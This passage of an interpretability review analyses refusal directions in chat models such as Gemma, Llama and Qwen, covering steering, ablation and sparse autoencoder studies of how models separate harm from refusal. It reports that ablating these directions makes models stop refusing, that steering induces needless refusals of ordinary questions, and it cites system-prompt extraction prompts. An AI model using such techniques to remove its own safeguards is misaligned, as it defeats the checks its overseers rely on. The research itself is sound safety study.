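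Small samples explain little of this, because directions from fresh samples of the same set had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. To check whether the sets simply differ in subject, Joad and colleagues also had a language model label the subject of every prompt that was meant to be refused, without showing it which set the prompt came from. The largest of the 18 subject areas, violence and weapons, made up only 12 per cent of prompts, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets.

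The shared benign prompts are a bigger problem for interpreting the cosines. Suppose three unrelated sets of prompts have average activations of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If we use the third as the benign set, the directions for the other two are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. The cosine between two kinds of refusal can therefore fall in the middle of the reported range only because the researchers subtracted the same average from both.

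Differences between benchmarks may add to this similarity. SorryBench and CoCoNot prompts both differ from WildGuardMix prompts in style as well as purpose, and that shared difference would make their directions more alike. The four SorryBench directions had average cosines of 0.43 to 0.56 with the four non-safety directions. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, which each used benign prompts from their own benchmark, averaged 0.24 and 0.12. Safety and non-safety refusals may therefore have less in common at this stage than the overall average of 0.42 suggests.

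It is also unclear how far these directions represent refusal. The researchers computed a direction separating benign prompts the model had refused from benign prompts it had answered. This should be close to a general refusal direction, if one exists. But its average cosine with the direction separating refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones was 0.10, so the researchers concluded that the second direction reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests more than refusal in general. The benign-only direction was less stable between samples, though, so noise may explain part of the low cosine.

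### Whether the model refuses, and how

Because the directions differ so much, a direction derived from incomplete requests might produce clarifying questions only when something is missing. To test this, Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, and used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals. The table shows the range of refusal rates for each group of directions.

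| Steering strength | Safety group: harmful prompts refused | Safety group: benign prompts refused | Other group: harmful prompts refused | Other group: benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse nearly every request. A direction estimated from incomplete requests also worked on complete ones. Every direction that raised refusals of harmful prompts eventually raised refusals of benign prompts too. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob.

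The non-safety directions did require stronger steering. They produced about as many benign refusals at strength 60 as the safety directions did at 30. A single readout would explain this if the non-safety directions were less closely aligned with it.

The refusal rates before steering are less clear. The researchers built the test set so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. If it did, light steering must have cut refusals of benign prompts to 20–29 per cent while nearly doubling refusals of harmful prompts, which adjusting a single control would not do. But the true baseline may have been different. For Llama, the researchers list refusal rates of 44 and 26 per cent without steering, where the design implies 50 and 50.

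The directions differed most in the wording of the replies they produced. When Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering it along the direction for incomplete requests produced a request for more context. The direction for treating the model as a person produced a reply that it was an AI without feelings and couldn't steal anything. The crime direction produced a reply that stealing is wrong, and with the direction for unqualified advice, the reply added that it was not a lawyer.

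A model with one readout could produce these results. Suppose it refuses whenever the first of three numbers is high enough, and later layers use the other two to choose the words. A crime direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a capability direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of only 0.36. Each adds 0.6 to the first number per unit of steering, so they cause refusals equally well. The refusals are worded differently because the crime direction raises the second number and the capability direction raises the third.

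Joad and colleagues tested whether the wording of a refusal depends on the reason for declining or on the subject of the prompts. They used a language model to rewrite the 32 prompts from which a direction had been estimated, keeping the subject but changing the kind of refusal the prompts called for. They then estimated a new direction from the rewritten prompts and steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond a model's abilities, the number of Gemma's refusals that cited its abilities or identity rose from 6 to 26 of the 50.

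The other five rewrites had much smaller effects. Three turned non-safety prompts into safety ones, and safety-style refusals rose from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two turned safety prompts into ambiguous requests or requests for unsupported media, and had no measurable effect. The researchers suggest that a model that detects a harmful request gives a safety refusal however the request is phrased. They compared each result with the unsteered model, not with steering along the original direction, so the small shifts towards safety language could come from strong steering in general. Most of the evidence that the directions follow the reason for refusing therefore comes from one of the six rewrites.

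### Shared features and specific ones

If the directions have similar effects, they may combine the same features in different proportions. For example, if two directions combine the same two perpendicular features, one with weights of 3 and 1 and the other with weights of 1 and 3, their cosine is only 0.6.

Joad and colleagues looked for such ingredients with sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama. For each set, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on prompts the model had rightly refused than on benign prompts it had answered. They then averaged the directions of the top ten features and steered the model with that average. This made Gemma refuse 71 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts and 65 to 100 per cent of benign ones. Steering with random groups of features had much weaker effects.

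Llama's results were less tidy. Steering it strongly along features from the crime set made it refuse 98 per cent of benign prompts but only 59 per cent of harmful ones, so the steering evidently did something besides increase refusal.

For each set, the researchers also rebuilt the original direction from a small group of top-ranked features, weighting each feature by how active it was. The rebuilt directions had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, so a few features account for most of each direction.

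To find out how many features the sets share, they listed the top 1,000 of Gemma's 16,384 features for each set. All 11 lists had 591 features in common at layer 9, 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31. An appendix gives much higher counts of 878 to 893, but these can't be right if its figures for pairs of lists are correct. Some pairs share only 731 to 787 features, and every pair must share any feature that is on all 11 lists.

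The researchers describe a core of features for refusal in general and a longer tail of features for particular styles or subjects. They had GPT-4 describe features based on the prompts that activated them most. Features common to all the sets responded to content such as disinformation and requests for prohibited material. More specific features responded to anonymous threats in the hate-speech set, or to requests for drawings and audio transcription in the set of unsupported requests.

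These descriptions depend heavily on the example prompts given to GPT-4. It described one feature as detecting malware and doxxing requests when the examples came from the crime set, but as detecting requests to translate or transcribe attached media when the examples were unsupported requests. The feature might represent something broader that both have in common, or several unrelated things.

The size of the core is also a poor guide to how much of refusal is shared. At layer 20, the lists for hate speech and for requests that treat the model as a person share 936 of 1,000 features, although the two directions have a cosine of only 0.42. Each feature on a list counts equally, whether it separates the prompts strongly or barely at all. CoCoNot's safety set had the most features of its own, yet its direction is among the closest to the others. There is good evidence that different refusals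 share important features, but not that they share any particular proportion of them.

### Removing directions

Ablation is a stricter test than steering of whether refusals depend on the same thing. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and measured the share of prompts that the model stopped refusing, using a common test pool drawn from all 11 sets.

Most directions estimated from a single set had little effect. In Gemma, ten of the 11 affected at most 3.1 per cent of refusals, and the crime direction affected 14.1 per cent. Qwen had three clear exceptions. The crime direction affected 48.3 per cent of refusals, the direction for CoCoNot's safety set affected 59.5 per cent, and the over-refusal direction affected 73.5 per cent according to the main text and 91.8 per cent according to the appendix. In Gemma, the over-refusal direction affected only 1.3 per cent. Its construction suggests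 that it isolates harm from similar wording, which would make its large effect in Qwen less surprising but would not explain its small effect in Gemma.

The main text also reports that a direction estimated from all 11 sources affected 69.5 per cent of refusals in Llama, 81.1 per cent in Gemma and 87.1 per cent in Qwen. This would suggest that each source captures one part of refusal and that a mixture captures most of it. The detailed results in the appendix don't support that reading:

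- The Qwen figure belongs to a direction estimated from WildGuardMix alone.
- The Gemma and Llama figures are the best of five runs with prompts that the researchers had filtered further.
- A plain mixture of all 11 sources affected an average of 35.0 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 45.8 per cent in Gemma and 37.9 per cent in Llama. The five runs in Qwen ranged from 16.8 to 63.8 per cent.

The plain mixture still did better than most single sources, but breadth alone doesn't explain the differences. The Llama figures have another weakness, because the test prompts were ones a Qwen model had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without any intervention.

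The results for safety appear to contradict each other. According to the main text, ablating the "safety-derived direction" nearly eliminates safety refusals, yet the direction for general harmful requests from WildGuardMix affected only 1.8 per cent of refusals in Gemma. These seem to be two different directions, tested on different prompts. The appendix doesn't specify which prompts the first direction came from, and it reports the effect on each set separately instead of on the common pool.

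Even so, the low figure is hard to explain. A different selection of WildGuardMix prompts gave a direction that affected 75.8 per cent of Gemma's refusals, although directions from fresh samples of that set had an average cosine of 0.98. Either how the researchers selected the prompts had a large effect, or something else differed between the tests. It would be risky to conclude from the low single-source figures that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

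Each set of prompts contained 47 that Gemma had originally refused. After ablation of the safety-derived direction, Gemma refused none of the prompts about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of those in the four non-safety sets. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore depended on a direction estimated from safety prompts.

Joad and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to further components that the safety direction doesn't capture. A simpler explanation for some of them is that WildGuard sometimes counts a request for missing material as a refusal. Even a model with no tendency to refuse may have to ask for a recording it was told to transcribe but never received. WildGuard agreed with human annotators on 96.3 per cent of the XSTest replies where the annotators agreed among themselves, but many of the replies they disagreed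 on were requests for clarification or partial answers. The number of remaining refusals may therefore overstate how much of the decision to refuse is separate from the safety direction.

### Changing the words of a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied questions about a model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", which models also often refuse. Gemma 2 9B tends to refuse these questions by describing itself as a language model, and to refuse harmful requests by warning of danger. The researchers tested whether they could make the model warn of danger when it refuses questions about its instructions.

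The researchers first fitted two linear classifiers, one to separate ten harmful requests from ten ordinary questions and the other to separate ten self-reference prompts from the same questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. With only ten prompts per category, this is weak evidence by itself, so the researchers relied on interventions to show what the directions do.

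The main experiment used a difference-in-means direction between harmful and ordinary prompts, which had a cosine of 0.68 with the classifier's direction. When this direction was added to Gemma's activations at increasing strength, the average number of safety terms, such as "harmful" and "illegal", in its replies to ten new self-reference prompts rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16.

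The change was typical of the replies, and the averages understate it because one original reply, with 13.6 safety terms per 100 tokens, pulled up the original average. Half of the original replies contained no safety terms. The median rose from about 1 to 11.3 per 100 tokens. In one case, Gemma originally declined to share its system prompt because the information was confidential. After the intervention, it replied that sharing it would be "irresponsible and harmful".

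The researchers counted Gemma as refusing more than 80 per cent of the prompts throughout, but they included deflections, in which the model changes the subject without openly refusing. In a separate assessment, a judge model classed 35 per cent of Gemma's ordinary replies to self-reference prompts as deflections. In some of the examples, a deflection became a formal refusal, so the intervention changed more than vocabulary. This shift would also count as a change of vocabulary, because the list of safety terms included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide".

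The reverse intervention had a smaller absolute effect. When the researchers added the self-reference direction to activations on harmful prompts, phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They describe the asymmetry as roughly tenfold, but the rises were 7.8 terms per 100 tokens for the first intervention and 2.5 for the reverse, a factor of about three. The self-reference direction had the larger relative effect because its phrases started near zero. It isn't clear which comparison is fairer, since the two word lists differ in length and in the kinds of phrases they contain.

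Khindkar and Povarova also used a sparse autoencoder to induce refusals of ordinary questions. They set 250 harm-related features to the values they usually have on harmful prompts, and Gemma refused 8 of 50 questions. For example, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this "potentially dangerous". Self-reference features produced 7 refusals, in which the model tended to describe itself as an AI that couldn't learn a language. Random features produced none in 150 attempts. The features therefore influenced both whether the model refused and how it worded the refusal, as in Joad and colleagues' experiments, though the effect on whether it refused was small.

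The main result also held in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where safety terms rose from 1.72 to 6.37 per 100 tokens at a moderate strength. The output became incoherent at most of the later layers and higher strengths the researchers tried. The evidence is limited to ten fitting prompts per category, ten test prompts for the main experiment and one model family.

### Separate triggers and a shared decision

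Some of Khindkar and Povarova's results suggest that separate mechanisms are involved in refusing different kinds of request. Switching off harm-related features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 100 to 55 per cent, but refusals of self-reference prompts stayed at 100 per cent. Switching off self-reference features reduced refusals of self-reference prompts to 35 per cent and refusals of harmful prompts only to 95 per cent.

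The second effect was mostly a change of style, and the model disclosed little more than before. According to the judge model, formal refusals of self-reference prompts fell from 65 to 40 per cent, but deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent, and only 10 per cent of replies were neither. For harmful prompts, 25 per cent of replies were no longer refusals or deflections, so the change also affected whether the model refused.

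This pattern could arise because each kind of request has its own complete path to a refusal, or because separate detectors feed a common later stage. To distinguish these possibilities, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the experiment at three of the model's 42 layers. The self-reference features had some effect from layer 9, while the harm features had almost none until layer 20. The researchers took this as evidence for separate paths.

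But detectors that feed a common stage could also finish at different layers, and the results at layer 31 fit that structure better. Switching off the harm features at layer 31 made the model more compliant with self-reference prompts too, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35). The strongest harm features at that layer respond to apologies and safety warnings, while those at layer 9 respond to content such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. The later features seem to have more to do with producing a refusal than with recognizing the request.

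In both studies, the "several refusal directions" are most plausibly several triggers and several ways of wording a refusal, with a largely shared decision to refuse. Steering along any of Joad and colleagues' directions leads to the same behaviour, and a direction from safety prompts affects most refusals made for other reasons. The decision is probably not completely shared, since features for one kind of request can change refusals of that kind without affecting refusals of another. These directions come from groups of requests, unlike the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

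All of these experiments used fairly small models that answer directly. Reasoning models first write out a chain of thought, and Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the changing internal state this creates may make refusal harder to control. The computation that determines refusal happens just before the reply in a chat model, but it could be spread over many tokens in a reasoning model.

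The choice of token matters for chat models too. Both Joad et al. and Khindkar and Povarova read activations just before the reply, where Zhao et al. found refusal to be the main signal. That may be why crime and hate speech look so alike here. Differences between kinds of harm could be clearer in activations at the end of the user's instruction.

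## Judging that a request is harmful, category by category

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. They studied the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The researchers first observed that refusal depends on the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after the instruction. With these tokens, the models refused 96 to 100 per cent of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. Without them, Llama 2 refused 85.3 per cent, Qwen2 81.3 per cent and Llama 3 58.9 per cent. At the end of the instruction, each model has the whole request but often isn't yet set to refuse. The researchers suspected that activations at this point mainly represent whether the request is harmful.

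### Requests where harm and refusal disagree

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so an activation that separates the two groups could represent either harm or refusal. Telling harm from refusal requires harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. For instance, Llama 3 refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

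For each layer and token position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests, and separately those of accepted harmless requests. They then scored each mismatched request, with activation x, by

s(x) = cos(x, average of refused harmful) − cos(x, average of accepted harmless)

A request with cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful group. A negative score puts it closer to the accepted harmless group. The mismatched requests switched groups between the two tokens:

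| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

The requests grouped by harm at the end of the instruction in all three models. They grouped by refusal at the end of the prompt, though only in the later layers of Llama 2. The researchers also tried several neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where both harmful requests that were accepted and harmless requests that were refused grouped by harm in every model.

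In the harmful half of this test, a difference between benchmarks could explain part of the switch. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. With the full prompt, the models accepted almost nothing from either, so the researchers added SorryBench to find accepted requests. Accepted requests were easier to find for the end of the instruction, because the models refuse less without the fixed tokens, so the researchers may have tested the two positions on different requests. The refused harmless requests avoid this problem because they all came from XSTest, and they switched groups too.

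Averaging the scores over all layers gives each request one harm score and one refusal score. In Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had clearly negative harm scores, and many harmful requests that it accepted had positive ones. Many of the model's mistakes therefore seem to arise after it has correctly separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

### A question that separates the two directions

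Zhao and colleagues next computed a harm direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt, both by difference-in-means. Adding either one to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. The harm direction, at its best layer, made Llama 3 refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100 per cent. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

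Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task that the two directions would affect differently. They gave the model a description of what a user wanted and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. A direction that makes a harmless request look harmful should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave it at "No".

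In Qwen2, adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed answers to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The patterns were similar with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3.

Answering "No" to a question in this task isn't a refusal, so the task doesn't show that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. The task is more informative about the harm direction, which would have pushed answers towards "No" if it simply promoted refusal. Nor does that direction seem to simply promote agreement, since it also caused refusals of ordinary requests. But it caused the most refusals in Llama 3, while the question task gave its clearest results in Qwen2, so the two pieces of evidence are strongest in different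 models.

The comparison was also uneven. The researchers added the harm direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when added only to the instruction. That weak effect suggests that the refusal direction works mainly through the later tokens.

A replication supports the result in Qwen but not in Llama. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5 14B along its harm direction flipped 33 per cent of answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering flipped 23 per cent at first. In a later test that matched the size of the steering vectors and added a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none and pushed answers slightly towards "safe".

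### How separate are harm and refusal?

Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The Llama 2 figure is weaker evidence for two concepts than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues computed both directions largely from the same contrast, refused harmful requests against accepted harmless ones, and changed only the token at which they read the activations.

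A model's harm direction can change with the way its activations are read. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two harm directions in four chat models of about a billion parameters or less. One was computed from activations at the last token of the prompt, and the other from the maximum of each activation entry across the prompt. The layer and prompts were the same, but the two directions were 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.29). Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9 when applied to activations read by the other method.

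In GPT-OSS-20B, harm and refusal directions both read at the end of the instruction had a standardized cosine of 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson discounts this figure because the two directions came from overlapping sets of examples, which made a close match almost inevitable. Cosines alone are a poor way to decide whether harm and refusal are separate.

The overlap between the harm and refusal directions also varies with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between them at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that it peaked around layer 12 and fell through the late layers. The paper reports that the directions separate in this way in five model families. In Llama 3 8B, steering caused the most refusals at layer 9 for the harm direction and layer 11 for the refusal direction. If the two versions of Llama are similar, these layers are close to where the directions overlap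 most, and some of the harm direction's 94 per cent refusal rate may come from that overlap.

Experiments that change a model's refusals give better evidence that it represents harm separately from refusal. Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the four models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Harm was as easy to detect as in the original models, with AUROCs within 0.003 of theirs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they accepted harmful requests, and the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

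The signal for harm also seems to develop earlier in training than the signal for refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a linear probe can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models, which have not yet had chat training. The early attention layers expose information about harm, and the MLPs write the refusal signal. Chat training strengthens this signal and makes it more specific to harmful prompts. In OLMo 3, whose developers publish intermediate versions, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.155 between the chat model's refusal direction and the direction from the same contrast in the base model. So chat training appears to build most of the refusal signal and connect it to a distinction the base model could already make.

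### Different harms, similar refusals

Zhao and colleagues tested whether this earlier signal differs by kind of harm. They computed a harm direction and a refusal direction for each of the 11 CatQA categories, then averaged each direction's cosine similarity with the same kind of direction in the other ten categories. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

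Suppose each category's direction is a unit vector made up of a part common to all categories and a part specific to that category, and that these parts are all perpendicular to each other. The cosine between two categories' directions then equals the squared length of the common part. A cosine of 0.6 means that 40 per cent of the squared length is specific to the category, and a cosine of 0.89 means that 11 per cent is. Under this assumption, the model has substantially different representations of requests for hate speech and for scams just after reading the instruction, but the differences have mostly disappeared by the time it is about to refuse.

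The fragmentation is therefore mainly in the judgement of harm. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also supports this. It finds that refusal directions for harmful requests are highly consistent across tasks, and that ablating a single direction reduced refusals of such requests from 68 to 20 per cent.

Other studies found lower cosines between refusal directions, but they compared a wider range of requests, so their results don't necessarily conflict with the figure of 0.89.

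| Directions compared | Where the activations come from | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and other categories, harm directions (Zhao and colleagues) | end of the instruction | 0.6 on average |
| Hate and other categories, refusal directions (Zhao and colleagues) | end of the prompt | 0.89 on average |
| Harmful, unsupported, incomplete and other requests (Joad and colleagues) | just before the reply | typically 0.4–0.6 |
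| Harmful requests and questions about the model itself (Khindkar and Povarova) | just before the reply | 0.25 |

Joad and colleagues included requests that a model declines because something is missing or because it lacks an ability, and those refusals also differ in style. Khindkar and Povarova compared only two kinds of request and got a similar cosine, 0.28, in a smaller Gemma model. Zhao and colleagues' categories all belong to one list of prohibited uses. Refusals made for different reasons can therefore have quite different directions, even if the directions for refusing different harms are nearly parallel. Joad and colleagues left earlier token positions to future work, so their results don't show how much their categories differ at the end of the instruction.

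Comparing 0.6 with 0.89 requires some caution because activations just before the reply vary along relatively few dimensions. In four models, Reblitz-Richardson estimated between 8 and 15 effective dimensions at the token where the prompt ends and the reply begins, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the request in the three models with a reported figure. Unrelated directions have larger cosines when there are fewer dimensions. In OLMo 3, about one in twenty would exceed 0.41 by chance at the token before the reply. A cosine of 0.89 is still far above chance, but part of its lead over 0.6 may arise because the categories have fewer dimensions along which to differ.

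Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the category differences affect behaviour. They gave Qwen2 the question task with requests from the hate category and subtracted one harm direction at a time to make the requests look harmless. The table shows how often the model then answered "No" at the best layer for each direction.

| Harm direction subtracted | Answers of "No" to hate requests |
|---|---|
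| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

If the model had a single direction for harm, all four should have worked about equally well. The equal success of adult content shows that the model's boundaries don't exactly follow the list of categories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model represents harm in the two categories similarly.

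The lengths of the vectors may explain some of the other differences. The researchers' formula adds or subtracts the difference between two averages without scaling it to a standard length. Questions about lobbying probably differ less from ordinary questions than racist abuse does, which would give the political campaigning category a shorter vector and a weaker effect. Averaging vectors that point in different directions also produces a shorter vector. If all 11 vectors had equal lengths and cosines of 0.6 with each other, their average would be 20 per cent shorter than any one of them.

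Subject matter could also explain the low cosines, since questions about religious hatred differ from everyday instructions in topic as well as in harm. Finding out how much of the difference is due to harm requires harmless requests on the same topics.

### Separating general harm from the rest

Park and colleagues wrote such requests and built 100 matched pairs for each of the 11 CatQA categories, 20 from each subcategory. They also built a set of 100 pooled about evenly across categories. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and read activations at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had done for harm.

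They computed a harm vector v for each category by difference-in-means, and a general harm vector from the pooled set in the same way. Scaling the general vector to length one gives a direction g. The *category residual* is what remains of v after removing its component along g:

residual = v − (v · g)g

If v = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0), their dot product is 3, so the component of v along general harm is (3, 0). Subtracting it leaves a residual of (0, 4), which is at right angles to general harm. Park and colleagues repeated the calculation at every layer because both vectors change between layers.

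A feature that a few categories share would also survive the subtraction, so a "category residual" may not be unique to one category. Suppose all 11 harm vectors have a first entry of 3, and the second entry is 4 for hate and adult content and 0 for the rest. The pooled vector is then (3, 0.73). Removing the component of (3, 4) along it leaves about (−0.75, 3.09), so both residuals keep most of the feature that only hate and adult content share. This could be why the adult content direction worked so well on hate requests in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

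The matched pairs remove much of the difference in topic, but not all of it. One pair on financial advice contrasts a plan to put all one's savings into a single meme stock with an overview of why diversification reduces risk, so the prompts differ in more than harm. Park and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal always occur together in their data. Reading activations at the end of the instruction should reduce the influence of refusal but can't rule it out.

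### What the residuals do

If the residuals contained only topic, adding them to harmless requests would not make the requests seem harmful. Park and colleagues tested this by asking Zhao and colleagues' question about 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca. They added each residual at every layer, but only to the instruction's tokens, and counted how many more answers became "Certainly".

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects. The other five, which include malware, fraud and political campaigning, had little or no effect. Park and colleagues conclude that some residuals carry information about harm, while others mainly represent the category's topic.

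They then added the residuals to the whole prompt, including the fixed tokens at the end, and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that it had answered before. To compare models, they ranked the 11 categories by the size of the effect and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Models compared | Agreement on harm judgements | Agreement on refusals |
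|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Largely the same residuals make a request look harmful in each model, but the ones that lead to refusal vary more between models. For example, the adult content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

The largest gap between judgement and refusal was in Qwen. On harmless requests, the hate residual raised harm judgements by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals of only 1.0 per cent, while the illegal activity residual raised harm judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals of 7.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues had found similarly that the harm direction caused far fewer refusals in Qwen2 than the refusal direction did, and they suggested that a signal of harm isn't always enough to cause refusal.

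This gap is an extreme case. Within each model, residuals with a larger effect on judgement also tended to have a larger effect on refusal, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen.

The refusal rankings may also be noisy. The Qwen percentages match counts out of 99 requests, which would mean that the hate residual caused one refusal and the illegal activity residual seven. With counts this small, a few different replies could reorder the categories. The correlations are also imprecise because they use only eleven categories. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.59, and about 0.6 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.89. The difference between judgement and refusal is consistent across the three pairs of models, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in two of them.

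One plausible reason models differ here is that their refusals may draw on different information. Reblitz-Richardson built a subspace of directions for moral content from three datasets of stories and ethical judgements, then swapped parts of the activation between matched requests to see how much of the effect on refusal carried over. In OLMo 3, swapping the moral subspace reproduced 66 per cent of the full swap's effect on moral judgement but only 24 per cent of its effect on refusal, about as much as swapping a single harm direction did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral subspace accounted for 79 per cent of the effect on judgement and 85 per cent of the effect on refusal. The figure for refusal in Qwen2.5 7B was 54 per cent, but it comes from only 19 pairs of requests. Moral content isn't the same as a harm category, but the experiment shows that two models can hold similar information and use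 different amounts of it when refusing.

Park and colleagues' choice of steering strength limits what their results can show. They scaled every residual within a layer to the same length, a fixed fraction of the general harm vector's length. This scaling avoids the problem with raw vectors in Zhao and colleagues' category test, but it gives a category with v = (3, 0.4) the same push along its residual as one with v = (3, 4). The results therefore show what a residual can do at a given strength, not how much it contributes when a model reads an ordinary request. The fraction was 0.25 for Gemma and Llama but 0.6 for Qwen, which barely responded to 0.25, so effect sizes can't be compared across models.

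The judgement and refusal tests compared steered models with unsteered ones and did not include random directions as controls. The failed replication in Llama 3.1 shows why such controls matter. The weaker residuals serve as a partial control. They were just as long as the hate and adult content residuals but had little effect on the answers, so the large effects of those two can't come from disturbing the activations in general.

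### How a residual strengthens general harm

A residual is perpendicular to the general harm vector at the layer where it is added, but Park and colleagues found that it usually makes activations at later layers more aligned with that vector. They added a residual at one layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, and measured the cosine between the activation and the general harm vector at each later layer. Most residuals increased this cosine more than random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm. The increase was typically largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with steering strength.

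This could happen in two ways, and the worked case illustrates both. In the first, a later layer computes general harm from the residual. If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, (0, 4) becomes (2, 4), which has a component of 2 along (1, 0). A model might work this way if it first detected something specific, such as contempt for an ethnic group, and then represented the request as harmful.

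In the second case, the residual stays the same but the general harm direction changes between layers. Layers add to the activation without replacing it, so much of what the researchers add at one layer is still there several layers later. If general harm lies along (1, 0) at the first layer and along (0.8, 0.6) at a later one, the residual (0, 4) starts with no component along the general harm direction and later has one of 2.4, without any further computation on the residual.

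The random controls can't distinguish these explanations. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to general harm at every layer, and the model is unlikely to use it to compute anything about harm. Removing it would therefore have little effect under either explanation. Both explanations do imply that removing general harm at one layer doesn't keep it out of later layers.

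This complicates the earlier result that some residuals make harmless requests look harmful. Park and colleagues added the residuals at every layer, so general harm could have built up and produced the "Certainly" answers. Ablating general harm in the later layers while steering with the hate residual could test this. If the model still judged harmless requests to be harmful, the residual would carry a kind of harm that the general direction misses, and training on labels for other categories might not teach it. If the effect disappeared, the hate residual would be a separate way of triggering a judgement that all the categories share.

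Park and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated their experiments on a second set of 100 Alpaca instructions, so the choice of test requests probably matters little. It is less certain that the results hold for other models or other lists of harms, because they tested only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used one list. Measurement is also a concern because they identified refusals by stock phrases and harm judgements by one word near the start of the answer. The general harm direction also depends on the list. CatQA has separate categories for fraud, economic harm and malware but groups hate, harassment and violence together. A list with three categories for hate and one for fraud would move the general direction towards hate and shrink the hate residual, even if the model stayed the same.

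## How many dimensions harm occupies, and what distorts the count

Two studies measured harm directions using the harm categories in CatQA and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Zhao and colleagues found different directions for different categories in all three of their models, with clearer separation in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in the older Llama 2. Shah and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories and described the space spanned by the probe directions as "strikingly low-rank", with one dominant direction.

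How much a model can learn from weak labels depends on how much the categories share, so it matters whether the dominant direction represents harm or is a by-product of how the researchers compared prompts.

### The rank of 55 probes

Shah and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe to tell ten CatQA questions from ten ordinary Alpaca prompts. The probes used the attention output, which is what a layer's attention step adds to the residual stream, at every token of the prompt. Their accuracy averaged 90 per cent on test examples from the same data.

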